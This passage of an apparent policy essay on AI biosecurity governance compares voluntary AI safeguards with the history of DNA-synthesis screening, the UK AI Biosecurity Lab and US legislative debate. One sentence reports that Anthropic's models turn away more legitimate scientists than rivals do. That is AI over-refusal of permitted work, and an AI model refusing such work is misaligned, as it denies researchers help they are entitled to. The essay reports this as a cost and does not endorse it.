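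In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will start by working on detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the companies are mostly contributing credits for using their models and computers. These credits presumably cost the companies less than their stated value. The lab adds public capacity, but it will depend on firms whose products create part of the risk.

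Voluntary practice may also help legislators who don't know where to begin. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, suggested that Congress bring the industry together, work out which "self-imposed" rules companies could operate under, and build some form of certification from them. This is roughly how voluntary standards become law in other industries, but it only works if someone builds the certification. Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market launches in history would restrain themselves in the meantime.

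### The gene-synthesis precedent

Makers of synthetic DNA have a longer history than AI companies of combining voluntary practices with government guidance. In 2009, several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to check what customers ordered and who the customers were. The US health department published voluntary guidance the next year that also advised sellers to check both.

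No binding rules followed for the next fourteen years. The federal funding conditions of 2024 and the stricter ones of November 2026 do not cover privately funded buyers. Congress has still not passed a general requirement, seventeen years after the consortium began.

This history supports the view that voluntary work strengthens the content of public rules. The federal policy and the Senate bill both centre on the two checks that the companies adopted in 2009, and legislators can describe those checks in detail because companies have run them for years. Firms that screened also came to support regulation, since a law would stop competitors from undercutting them.

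The consortium's example is a warning that voluntary practices may delay binding rules. Voluntary screening by the largest DNA synthesis companies may have made the problem look more or less solved, even though an attacker needed only one seller that didn't screen. The consortium isn't to blame for all of the delay, because its members asked for binding rules and Congress is slow on most subjects. Legislators also rarely hurry to prevent something that hasn't happened, and no one has used synthetic DNA to start an epidemic.

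AI companies have less reason to want a law than DNA synthesis companies do. A screening mandate would add little cost for a DNA company that already screens orders, but a strict law on models could delay an AI company's most valuable product even if the company already had good safeguards. Some AI companies would still gain from a law. Anthropic's models refuse hazardous requests far more often than most rivals' models do, but they also turn away more legitimate scientists, so a common minimum standard would reduce the disadvantage of being strict.

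Inspectors would also find AI rules harder to enforce. They can send a DNA seller a test order for dangerous DNA and see whether the seller ships it, but they have no check as simple for whether a model gives "significant" help to a novice. The Forum's work on evaluations is useful groundwork for such a check, though the Forum has not yet agreed on a numerical threshold.

The AI industry also has much less time than the DNA synthesis industry has had. SecureBio estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If an AI law took as long as a DNA screening law has, counting from the Forum's founding, it would arrive after 2040. By then, many generations of capable models would be on computers that no regulator or company could reach.
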